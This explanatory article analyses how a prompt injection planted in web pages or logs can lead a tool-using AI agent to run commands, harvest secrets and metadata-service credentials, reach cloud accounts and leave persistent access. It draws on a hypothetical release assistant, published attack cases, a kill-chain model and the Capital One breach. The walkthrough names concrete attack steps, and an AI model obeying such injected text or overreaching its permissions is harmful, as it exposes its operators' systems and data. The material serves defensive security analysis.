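# How a Prompt Injection Spreads Through an AI Agent's Tools, from Local Files to Cloud Accounts to Persistent Access

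## What an agent's tools can reach, and the security terms needed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, run a command on a computer or send a request to a cloud service. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and ship software, and companies connect them to email, databases and cloud accounts. A *prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places an instruction in text the model will read, and the model acts on it as though it were part of its task. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term to 2022. A successful injection can make an agent take actions with whatever permissions it holds, whereas a plain chatbot would mostly just give a bad answer.

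The number of such actions is growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories for a single connection standard between November 2024 and February 2026. The share of tools that take actions, rather than look up information, rose over that period.

### How an agent runs a task

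*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a *prompt*, which contains the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some facts about the computer, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the contents of a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

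The model therefore never accesses a file or a network directly. It produces text that proposes a call, and the software around it handles that call. Anthropic calls this software the *harness*, which includes file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop itself. The harness can usually reach a great deal. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the reach of Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a programmer's terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

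The harness also determines which calls need a person's consent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and shell command (a *shell* is the program that runs typed commands). In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

Many tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way to connect agents to servers that offer tools. The prompt includes each tool's name, description and parameters. Bolin notes that Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the tool can reach. This sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits. Bolin also notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a session.

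### Instructions and data in one context

Everything the model works from is in its *context window*. In Claude Code, this holds the conversation, file contents, command output, saved notes from earlier sessions and the system's instructions. In Bolin's worked example, the model asks for a project's README, the text file that introduces the project, and the file's contents are added to the prompt a few entries below the user's request. If a stranger wrote the README, the prompt now includes the stranger's text. Each new prompt contains the previous one in full, so the model rereads a planted sentence at every later step, at least until the harness condenses the conversation into a summary.

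Codex labels its messages as coming from the system, the developer, the user or the assistant, in falling order of priority. But these labels only affect how much weight the model gives a passage. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine cannot execute the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank instructions by source lowers the rate at which they propose unauthorized actions. This makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out, and an attacker can usually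 try more than once.

In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In an *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and showed it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications the researchers built themselves. Bing's chat sidebar could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on the page worked even when a human reader could not see them. An attacker can put such text on a website or in a code repository, send it by email, or trick a user into copying and pasting it.

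Giving an agent a shell changes what a prompt injection can do. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a user asking a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's README contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant reads the line while carrying out the user's legitimate request, and the shell runs the program. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work from the assumption that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

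### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

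Hardy says the code for the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler a permission for an unrelated purpose. He attributes the problem to "authority stemming from two sources." The compiler held both its own permission and the user's, and it had no way to specify which to use for which file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy later preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that both name a file and grant access to it. With this design, a user without access to the billing file cannot pass the compiler a capability for that file.

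*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) carries the idea over to agents with a short definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. An agent that accesses a target is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the accompanying example, an employee with no right to see the personnel database asks for everybody's salary, and the agent, which has administrative access, fetches the list. The formula does not quite fit indirect injection, because the user may have every right to the target while whoever wrote the web page or email has none. It applies again if we substitute that writer for the user.

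Surapani and colleagues similarly treat injection as a failure of authorization, in which an agent acts on outside content with the user's authority. They trace a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that limited the task to reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that an email prompted the call.

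Programmers can fix a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". He advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Designers therefore need to limit the agent's authority.

### Least privilege and ambient authority

The classical rule for limiting that authority is *least privilege*, under which every program and user should get only the privileges the job requires. It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. People usually remember that it limits the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that it reduces the number of possible interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses less likely and leaves an auditor fewer programs to examine. This second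 reason concerns combinations of privileges, and it matters more for an agent than it did for most programs of 1975.

Least privilege is also harder to follow with agents. An agent is useful because it can work out what a task requires, and this tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Surapani and colleagues want the rule applied to which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the call may contain, how much data comes back to the model, and what a helper agent inherits.

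How a program holds its authority matters as well as how much it holds. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines *ambient authority* as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a building without keys, where each door opens when the right person walks up to it. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program asks to open a file, the system checks the account the program runs under, and the program doesn't choose which permission to use. An agent with ambient authority holds all its permissions at every step, whatever the task. If it could delete a database for a job yesterday, it can still do so while summarizing a web page today.

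Miller and colleagues trace Hardy's problem to this arrangement, in which a program cannot identify the authority it is using and so cannot tie that authority to a purpose. They add that separate keys let a program avoid this confusion but don't rule it out, because a program that tries every key until one fits is again at risk. An agent that searches a disk for any credential that works would be doing this.

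### Cloud identities and credentials

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and databases, which customers control by sending requests over the network. An *account* contains a customer's resources and separates them from everything else. Many companies keep one account for building and testing and another for the live service. Each request comes from an *identity*, which may be a named user or a *role* that a program or person takes on for a limited time. An agent's *execution role* is the role it runs under.

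A *policy* lists what an identity may do and to which resources. A narrow policy might permit only uploads to one storage folder. Policies can contain *wildcards*, usually asterisks, that match anything in their place, such as every storage action or every resource in the account. Wildcards save the work of finding out which permissions a program will need, but they also grant permissions that nobody considered.

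An identity that may edit policies, create keys or assign roles to new programs can end up with access not listed in its own policy. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether a user named O'Hara can get at a file X. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara may change who can change that list, and so on. An *escalation path* is a sequence of permitted actions that ends in more access than the task's designers intended.

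Programs prove their identity with secrets. A *long-lived key* works until someone revokes it, and in most setups it works from any computer. Surapani and colleagues note that anyone who has such a key can use it, and that the service receiving it cannot distinguish the intended agent from an injected call. *Temporary credentials* expire, typically within hours. Programs on a cloud machine can get them from the *metadata service*, an internal network address that supplies credentials for the machine's role. This is an improvement because nobody has to store a key on the disk. But unless the operator restricts access to that address, any program on the machine can request the credentials, including a command that an agent runs in its shell. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but not what an attacker can do with it before then.

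The large providers let customers restrict an agent's identity to certain tools or resources, which Surapani and colleagues regard as the closest thing in use to a check on each call. These controls do not account for which user's task justifies a call, or what the agent did just before. For example, a policy may reasonably permit an agent to read confidential files and send email, but the agent could then leak a file by reading it and emailing its contents.

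### A release assistant

Suppose a small software company runs a *release assistant*, an agent that prepares each new version of its product. Nothing in this setup is unusual. The agent runs on a machine in the company's build account, under a local user called "builder" and an execution role called the release role. For each version, it reads the public release notes of the libraries the product uses, compares them with the company's code, runs the tests, builds the package and uploads it to a storage folder. The harness requires a person's approval for the upload and runs everything else without approval.

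| Tool | What the task needs | What the tool can reach | Under whose identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Release notes of a dozen libraries | Any public web page | None: an anonymous visitor |
| File reader | The product's source code | Every file open to "builder", including an old settings file with an engineer's long-lived key | "builder" |
| Shell | Test and build commands | Any program "builder" can run, the network and the metadata service | "builder", and the release role through the metadata service |
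| Cloud client | Uploads to one folder | All storage in the build account, through a wildcard; also the right to start programs there and assign them existing roles | The release role, with temporary credentials |

The engineer's key belongs to the production account, where the engineer is an administrator. It has been in the settings file since a hurried repair. The release assistant doesn't need the key, but that offers little protection. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a conference talk by two members of NVIDIA's AI security staff, gives the rule of thumb "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it".

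The web reader is the main route by which strangers' text gets into the context, even though it looks like the safest of the four tools because it holds no credentials and changes nothing. The shell can do most of what the other tools do, including fetching pages, reading the same files and calling the cloud under the same role. Removing the file reader would leave the engineer's key just as exposed, because the shell could still read it.

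One claim that needs testing is that a compromise of an agent like this one can cross layers. An instruction on a web page could lead the agent to a secret on the disk, the secret could give access to a cloud account, and the account could be used to set up access that lasts after the session ends. Each step is possible in theory. Whether an attack can complete all of them depends on how often models follow such instructions, which secrets are left accessible on real machines, and which checks interrupt the sequence.

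The other claim, that each privileged tool multiplies the paths to escalation, holds only for tools that open combinations the existing tools do not already allow. The release assistant's file reader opens hardly any, because the assistant's shell can already read files. Lynch and Harang explain that if an application makes its model calls in a fixed order, its designer knows the whole flow of data in advance, but once calls can loop back, as they do in an agent, the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Most of those paths, however, are of no use to an attacker.

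## How an injected instruction moves from files to cloud to lasting access

In a *cascade*, an attacker uses what they gain in one layer to reach the next, and each move is a *hop*. A full cascade through the release assistant takes four hops: from a web page to a command on the build machine, from the command to a secret, from the secret to a cloud identity, and from that identity to access that outlasts the session. Suppose the attacker has taken over the website of one small library that the product uses, but has no account with the company and knows nothing about its machines.

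### From a web page to a command

The attacker starts with only the ability to edit one public page. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls the harmless-looking document around an injected instruction its *carrier*, and notes that a carrier fails if the victim's system never retrieves it. Release notes make a good carrier because the release assistant has to read them for every version. Text from strangers also appears in places that few people think of as public. *LogJack* (2026) planted instructions in the cloud logs that debugging agents read. This attack requires no cloud permissions, only some influence over the error messages an application logs.

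Once the page enters the context, the model proposes a shell command, and the harness runs it because only uploads need approval. The attacker's command now runs on the company's machine as "builder". *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that researchers at Tenet Security found attacks of this sort that could trick coding agents into running arbitrary code.

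The attacker often doesn't need to break the model's safety training to get this far. McHugh notes that the literature uses "privilege escalation" for both *alignment bypass*, which gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, and *capability abuse*, which steers an agent into using permissions it already holds. Capability abuse doesn't require overcoming a refusal. Downloading and running a setup program is ordinary work for a build agent, so a request to do so may not look like something the model should refuse.

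Surapani and colleagues would ask what authority the web page can cause the agent to use. Here, the page can cause the agent to do anything "builder" can do. A harness that ran only the product's own test and build commands, with fixed arguments, would have stopped this hop even if the model had followed the instruction.

### From a command to a secret

A command running as "builder" can read every file that account can read. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) observes that most current agents receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as access to the whole file system, when the task needs only certain project files. What the attacker gains depends on where the company keeps its secrets.

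A program such as a nightly build has to authenticate to the cloud when nobody is there to type in a secret, so somebody has to store the secret where the program can find it. The simplest place is a configuration file, and many projects keep one named ".env" beside the code. Programmers usually exclude this file from the shared repository to keep the secrets off the internet, but it remains on the disk in plain text. In an experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the injected instruction directed an agent with a shell to look for these files.

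Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Storing a secret in one keeps it out of the project's files, but a program normally passes its variables to every program it launches. If the harness holds a secret this way, the agent's shell commands also get a copy unless the harness removes it first.

A cloud provider's command-line client can store keys in a file in the user's home directory so that an engineer does not have to enter them for each command. The file often has a profile for each account the engineer works in, so it can hold both test and production keys.

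A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Build software assembles the image in layers. If one step copies a key into the image and a later step deletes it, the key is still in the earlier layer, and anyone who can download the image can recover it.

The metadata service supplies credentials without any of these files. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built its version partly so that people would stop copying secrets onto machines by hand, and only software on the machine can reach it, according to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. (SSRF, or server-side request forgery, means tricking a server into sending a request on an outsider's behalf.) Platforms built for agents can work the same way. BeyondTrust, a security vendor, says that Amazon's agent-hosting platform, Bedrock AgentCore, runs agents in small virtual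 machines and gives them the execution role's temporary credentials through a metadata service.

AWS has since added a second version of its service with more protection. A program must first open a session, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on, and then include the token it receives in every later request. By default, the reply that carries the token cannot travel beyond the machine. These measures stop outsiders from relaying requests through a faulty program. But a command that an agent runs in its shell runs on the machine itself, so it can open a session too. The second version would therefore do little to keep the release role's credentials from a hijacked release assistant.

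The attacker now has the engineer's long-lived key from the old settings file and temporary credentials for the release role. Deleting the settings file beforehand would have protected only the key. A sandbox that limited the shell to the source code and blocked access to the metadata service would have protected both.

### From a secret to a cloud identity

A secret is a short piece of text, and the shell has network access, so the attacker can get the agent to send the secret to another computer. The attacker can then send requests directly to the cloud provider without the agent. The harness's approval prompts, classifier and log of tool calls don't cover these requests, because they apply only to calls the agent makes. The provider checks whether the credential is valid and whether that identity's policy permits the action, and neither check depends on whether the request came through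 the harness.

The engineer's key makes the attacker an administrator of the production account, where the release assistant had no work to do. This greatly enlarges the *blast radius*, meaning everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. The release role's credentials are less valuable because they cover only the build account and expire within hours. The attacker can fetch new ones only while the agent is still running the attacker's commands. Even temporary credentials can give wide access if the role's permissions are broad. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack in which one chat message yielded credentials that gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

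A policy that restricts where a machine's credentials can be used from can stop this hop, and AWS publishes guidance on such policies. With one, AWS would reject the release role's credentials when they arrived from the attacker's own computer. The attacker could still send requests from the build machine through the agent's shell. The policy would therefore not prevent the intrusion, but it would keep the attacker dependent on the agent and make the intrusion easier to end. The engineer's key would need a separate restriction, because engineers use personal keys from more than one machine.

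Some attacks don't require stealing credentials. The release assistant's cloud client already acts under the release role, so an injected instruction could make the assistant start a program in the build account. Straiker, another security vendor, demonstrated something similar against an agent that managed cloud infrastructure. A single web request led the agent to deploy a hostile container as part of a supposed repair, and the container survived the agent's recovery attempts for 20 minutes. The attack used no stolen credential or software flaw. Because every step went through the agent's tools, requiring approval for new containers could have blocked it, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who had copied the credentials and could use them outside those tools.

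### From a cloud identity to lasting access

*Persistence* is access or influence that outlasts the session in which the attacker gained it. The attacker's options depend on which identity they obtained in the previous hop. The engineer's key has administrator rights, so an attacker who holds it can create a new user. An attacker with the release role cannot create users, but can start programs in the build account and assign them existing roles.

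According to BeyondTrust, an attacker on AgentCore needs fewer permissions to take over an existing resource than to create a new one, but has to know the resource's identifier and gets only the role it already has. Creating a new resource requires permission to pass it a role, but lets the attacker choose which role. An attacker who controls the release assistant can therefore escalate by starting a program with the most powerful role available and using that role for whatever the release role could not do. Each set of temporary credentials expires within hours, but the metadata service issues new ones for as long as the program runs, so the attacker keeps access.

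Uploading a package never requires the right to assign roles, and removing that right from the release role would have blocked this path. No single restriction would contain the engineer's key in the same way, because an administrator can create lasting access in so many ways. The best place to stop that branch was two hops earlier, by keeping the key off the build machine.

An attacker can leave behind three forms of lasting access, each of which needs a different clean-up. The most direct is a new identity or key. The attacker creates a user, or adds a second key to an existing user, and can then return without the original secret or the agent. Revoking the stolen key does not remove this access.

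The attacker can also alter a *workload*, which is a program running in the cloud, or a *deployment pipeline*, the automated steps that build software and put it into service. *LogJack* cites a report by the security firm XM Cyber on eight ways to attack Bedrock, Amazon's AI service. All eight rely on permissions to change configurations, such as the right to update an agent or replace a function's code. A pipeline is the more serious target because it can reproduce the attacker's change in every new version. The release assistant is part of a pipeline, and if an attacker changes the company's build script, the intrusion may spread to customers who install the result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the update channel as the place where supply-chain attacks persist.

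The third form is altered agent memory or configuration. McHugh distinguishes between when planted text is written and when an agent later reads it. In an example from *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), text in a GitHub issue led the coding agent Cline to write two files, even though the model had detected the injection. One was a rules file that Cline reads at the start of each session, and the other held Cline's settings. An attack like this can go straight from the first hop to persistence, without a secret or a cloud identity.

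*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. None of the benchmarks it covers tests attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little basis for judging how well defences work against them. How long the altered memory lasts depends on where it is stored. A rules file on disk has no retention limit. In an AgentCore deployment documented by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the starter toolkit created a memory store with retention set to 30 days.

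| What the attacker leaves | How long it lasts | What removes it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new user, role or key | Until someone deletes it | Deleting every identity and key the attacker created | Revoking the stolen key; rebuilding the build machine; switching off the agent |
| An altered workload or pipeline | As long as the company runs it or builds from it | Restoring code, settings and roles from a copy older than the attack | Restarting the program; replacing its credentials |
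| Altered agent memory or configuration | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it; files have no expiry | Deleting the entry or file, then checking what the agent wrote afterwards | Ending the session; revoking cloud credentials |

Altered memory is the weakest of these for an attacker because it contains no credential. The attacker regains only what the agent can do, and only if the model follows the planted text again. It is also the easiest to overlook, since a team responding to a cloud intrusion will check keys and roles before it reads an agent's notes. Attackers can combine the three, and then the order of the clean-up matters, because an altered pipeline that runs under a powerful role can create a new key after the defenders delete the old one.

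### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts often break an attack down into a *kill chain*, a list of the stages it passes through. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published one for attacks on language-model applications in January 2026. They use *promptware* for prompts engineered to behave like malware, and divide its operation into seven stages:

1. *Initial access*: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
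2. *Privilege escalation*: the text overcomes the model's refusals, which is usually called jailbreaking.
3. *Reconnaissance*: the text gets the model to find out which files, tools and data stores it can reach.
4. *Persistence*: the instruction survives in the application's memory, or in documents that the application will retrieve again.
5. *Command and control*: the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
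6. *Lateral movement*: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices.
7. *Actions on objective*: the attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or does other damage.

Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation," the name of the second stage, to mean jailbreaking a model so that it does things it is able to do but has been trained or told not to do. In cloud security, the term means gaining permissions, as when the attacker starts a program with a stronger role. Jailbreaking changes no permissions in the cloud account. An attack can skip this stage if it asks only for things the model would do anyway, which McHugh calls capability abuse.

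In promptware, the model does the reconnaissance after the break-in, whereas in a conventional attack the attacker does it beforehand. An attacker who knows nothing about the release assistant's machine could therefore still find the old settings file. This is possible but not common. Only one of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues tabulate includes the reconnaissance stage, and they note that many attackers work out the later steps in advance for a particular application.

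They distinguish two forms of persistence, both of which fall under altered memory or configuration in the table above. An instruction in an old email or document takes effect only when the application retrieves it, while one in the application's long-term memory enters every later conversation. Command and control requires either form of persistence, plus an application that fetches outside content.

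The 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 each covered at most three stages. Of the 33 later ones, 22 covered four or five, according to the paper's breakdown of stages per period (its abstract gives at least 21, and its introduction at least 15). None covered more than five. The attacks clearly grew more elaborate, but the trend is weaker evidence of what criminals were doing, because the collection includes many researchers' demonstrations and researchers tend to publish what is new.

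Much of the release assistant's cascade falls outside these seven stages. Brodt and colleagues warn that once an attacker can run code, a separate, conventional kill chain may begin. In two of their cases, attacks on Anthropic's computer-use agent and on the coding agent Devin, the injection led the agent to run ordinary malware, which then handled remote control and persistence without the model. Cornelißen writes that only the first step of AgentCorruption was new and that cloud teams have known the rest for years.

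### The Capital One breach

The best-known example of that older pattern is the 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank that kept customer data on AWS. It involved no AI agent. The intruder, Paige Thompson, had worked as an engineer at AWS in 2015 and 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), Thompson built scanners to find servers with misconfigured web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website. The misconfiguration let outsiders run commands on the servers.

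Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019* explains how this gave Thompson access to the data. The firewall relayed Thompson's requests to the metadata service, which returned credentials for the firewall's role. That role had far more access than a firewall needs, including permission to list and read private storage. Thompson listed the bank's storage folders and copied their contents to a server at home. The indictment treats each copy command as an implicit false statement that it came from a user with permission to send it. As in the third hop, the weakness was that AWS could check whether the credential was valid but not who was using it.

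Thompson took data from more than 30 organisations, including Capital One. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* reports that over 100 million Capital One customers in the United States were affected. It also describes an altered workload, in which Thompson planted cryptocurrency mining software on new servers. The FBI arrested Thompson in July 2019, but the indictment dates the end of the mining offence to August 5 or later, which suggests that the planted programs kept running after the arrest.

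The indictment dates the first access to Capital One's data to about March 12. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson*, the bank learned of the intrusion on July 17, when a GitHub user who had seen Thompson's post about the theft alerted it. The bank confirmed the intrusion two days later.

Amazon and its critics disagreed over the cause. In a statement printed in KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall and denied that its identity system or metadata service had caused the breach in any way. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden criticized Amazon, saying that Google had protected customers against such forged requests since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. AWS replied that Thompson could have used other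 methods, given the access already gained. It also wrote that the bank's permissions were "likely broader than intended".

Both sides had a point, because a correctly configured firewall, a better-protected metadata service or a narrower role could each have interrupted the attack. AWS's reply is the best argument for the narrower role, because if an attacker has several ways to get a credential, limiting what the credential can do helps more than closing one of them.

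An agent changes the first hop of the attack more than the later ones. Thompson had to find a misconfigured server, and a company can scan for such faults and fix them. The release assistant has no comparable fault to fix, because its job is to read outside text and run commands. The second version of the metadata service, which AWS introduced after the breach, would probably have blocked Thompson's relayed requests, but it would not block requests from the agent's shell.

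An injected instruction could also save the attacker time by having the agent search for valuable data. Prosecutors said that Thompson spent hundreds of hours on the scheme. But injection is less reliable than a misconfigured firewall, which relays requests every time, because a model follows only some injected instructions. The attacker would fail more often, and any failure might leave traces in a log.

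Detection is probably harder with an agent. A firewall doesn't need to list storage folders, so a simple alarm could have flagged Thompson's requests. A release assistant reads files, starts programs and calls the cloud in a different order for every version, so a defender may not easily be able to tell whether one of those calls came from the task or from a web page.

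## Whether each added tool multiplies the paths to escalation

An *attack graph* maps the moves open to an attacker from each position in a system. Sheyner and colleagues generated these graphs for computer networks in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), using a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can enter. MulVAL, which Ou and colleagues published in 2005, instead describes the network as logical facts and applies rules to work out which privileges an attacker could obtain. Both deal mainly with servers that have known software flaws. The method also suits agents, but most of the moves in an agent's graph are actions the agent has permission to take.

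### Reach and path count

The nodes in a graph of the release assistant's surroundings are assets and identities, such as the agent's context, the "builder" account, the old settings file, the release role and the production account. An edge leads from one node to another if whoever controls the first can take a permitted action that gives access to the second. A node's *reach* is the set of nodes an attacker can get to from it. The *path count* from one node to another is the number of different routes an attacker can take, where two tools that make the same move count as two routes.

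A redundant tool adds paths without extending what an attacker can reach. The release assistant's shell can also read the settings file, so removing the file reader would cut the number of paths to that file from two to one but leave the attacker's reach unchanged. A single secret can extend that reach without any new tool. Deleting the engineer's key from the settings file would put the whole production account out of reach, even with every tool still in place.

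A defender can also compute reach without listing paths. They start at one node, mark every node one move away, and repeat from the newly marked nodes until no new ones appear. Reach cannot exceed the number of nodes, however many paths connect them.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a GitHub example in which an agent's authority depends heavily on its credential. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through an MCP server, using an older type of access token that covers every repository its user can open. This gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two of these tools, both read-only. A token limited to reading that repository would have blocked a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code, with no change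 to the server or its tools. Parkinson and colleagues therefore measure an agent's authority in pairs of an operation and a resource. If the user has 50 repositories, 40 tools make 2,000 such pairs, and the task needs two of them.

### Counting chains

A simple graph is limited here because some attacks need several capabilities at once. To steal a file through an injected instruction, an attacker needs a tool that takes in outside content, one that reads private data and one that acts on the outside world. A *chain* is one choice of tool for each of these three jobs.

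An agent with two tools for each of three jobs has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 chains. The table shows how different changes affect that number.

| Change to the six-tool agent | Chains | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | None |
| Add a third reader of outside content | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | None, if the other tools can already read the same private data and take the same actions |
| Add a shell that can do all three jobs | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | Whatever the shell's account can open and the other tools cannot |
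| Give an existing tool a more powerful key | 8 | Everything the key opens |
| Remove both readers of outside content | 0 × 2 × 2 = 0 | The attacker has no way in through these tools |

The claim is correct in this narrow sense, because a new tool does multiply the number of chains, though by less each time. The third tool for a job raises the count by half, and the eleventh raises it by a tenth. The shell has a larger effect because it adds to all three factors. The first tool for a job makes the largest change because it raises the count from zero.

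Lynch and Harang describe exponential growth in the number of possible tool-call sequences as a task gets longer. An agent that can call any of six tools at each step has 216 possible sequences of three calls and 46,656 of six. Most of these are useless to an attacker, such as reading the same file six times. If the length is fixed at three calls, doubling the number of tools that can do each job multiplies the number of chains by eight. This is a large increase, but the growth is cubic rather than exponential.

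Security checklists have been slow to cover chains of tools. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, including "parasitic" toolchains, in which individually harmless tools combine to leak data. They compared their list with the ten main risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and found that it describes risks one component at a time and omits paths through several tools. They think a newer OWASP list for agents comes closer but still lacks detail about MCP.

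### From paths to risk

More paths do not mean proportionally more successful attacks, because every path may depend on the same early step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model obeys a planted instruction with probability 0.2, and that each later route to the target then works with probability 0.5, independently of the others. With n routes, the attack succeeds with probability

0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

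The probability of escalation is 0.10 with one route, 0.15 with two and 0.175 with three. Adding more routes can't raise it above 0.2, because the model ignores the injected instruction in 80% of cases.

The routes are unlikely to be fully independent. If they all run through one sandbox, they will tend to work or fail together. In the extreme case, where one route's failure means that all of them fail, adding the second and third routes leaves the probability at 0.10.

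By the same arithmetic, a tool that adds a new way in helps the attacker more than a second later route does. If the attacker can plant text in two places, and the model obeys each independently with probability 0.2, the chance that it obeys at least one is 0.36. With a single later route, the attack then succeeds with probability 0.18. Repeated attempts help even more, since ten independent tries at 0.10 each succeed at least once with probability 0.65. On these numbers, a tool that lets the attacker keep trying is a bigger concern than a second file reader.

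Probability also doesn't measure damage. A key to the production account makes each successful injection far more harmful, even though it doesn't make the model any more likely to follow instructions in a web page. A count of paths or tools would not reflect that.

### Two definitions of escalation

The graph shows which actions an agent can take, but not which ones are escalation, because all of them are permitted. Two formal definitions of escalation differ on which actions qualify.

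Chu defines *semantic privilege escalation* as a sequence of calls that an agent's permissions allow individually but whose combined effect goes beyond what the user or operator meant to authorize. The leak described earlier, in which an agent reads a confidential file and then emails its contents, is an example. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns security teams that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take.

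The other definition applies to single actions. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from a user's request q and the minimal set of actions T_q needed to fulfil it. Any action τ outside that set is an escalation:

τ ∉ T_q.

Actions here include tool calls and messages between agents, with all their arguments. An email with the right text but the wrong recipient is therefore outside the set. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, an access-control system, on this definition.

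When the release assistant opens the old settings file, it has already escalated under Ji and colleagues' minimal-set definition, because preparing a release does not require that file. Chu's definition depends on where the sequence leads, so the escalation may come only when the agent sends the key elsewhere. The minimal-set definition catches escalation earlier, but it also flags harmless behaviour, such as running the tests twice when once would do.

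Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when outside input prompts them to, which looks optimistic. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than the job needed in over 30% of cases, which Parkinson and colleagues treat as a fault in how agents plan.

### How hard it is to specify the minimal set

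The larger difficulty is finding T_q at all. An oracle supplies it in the formal model, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody may know it in advance. An agent often has to start a task before it can determine what the task requires. The release assistant cannot determine which source files it needs until it has read the release notes, and an attacker might have written those notes. There may also be more than one minimal set, since the assistant can read a source file with either the file reader or the shell.

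*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports on a study in which frontier models, asked to estimate the permissions a task needed, left out some that were necessary and granted others that were sensitive or that the task never used. Making the models more cautious would reduce the second error but worsen the first. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives a task's permissions from parts of the user's request. They note that the division into parts can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader part than the user intended. They also find no agreed way to evaluate such systems. They would count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

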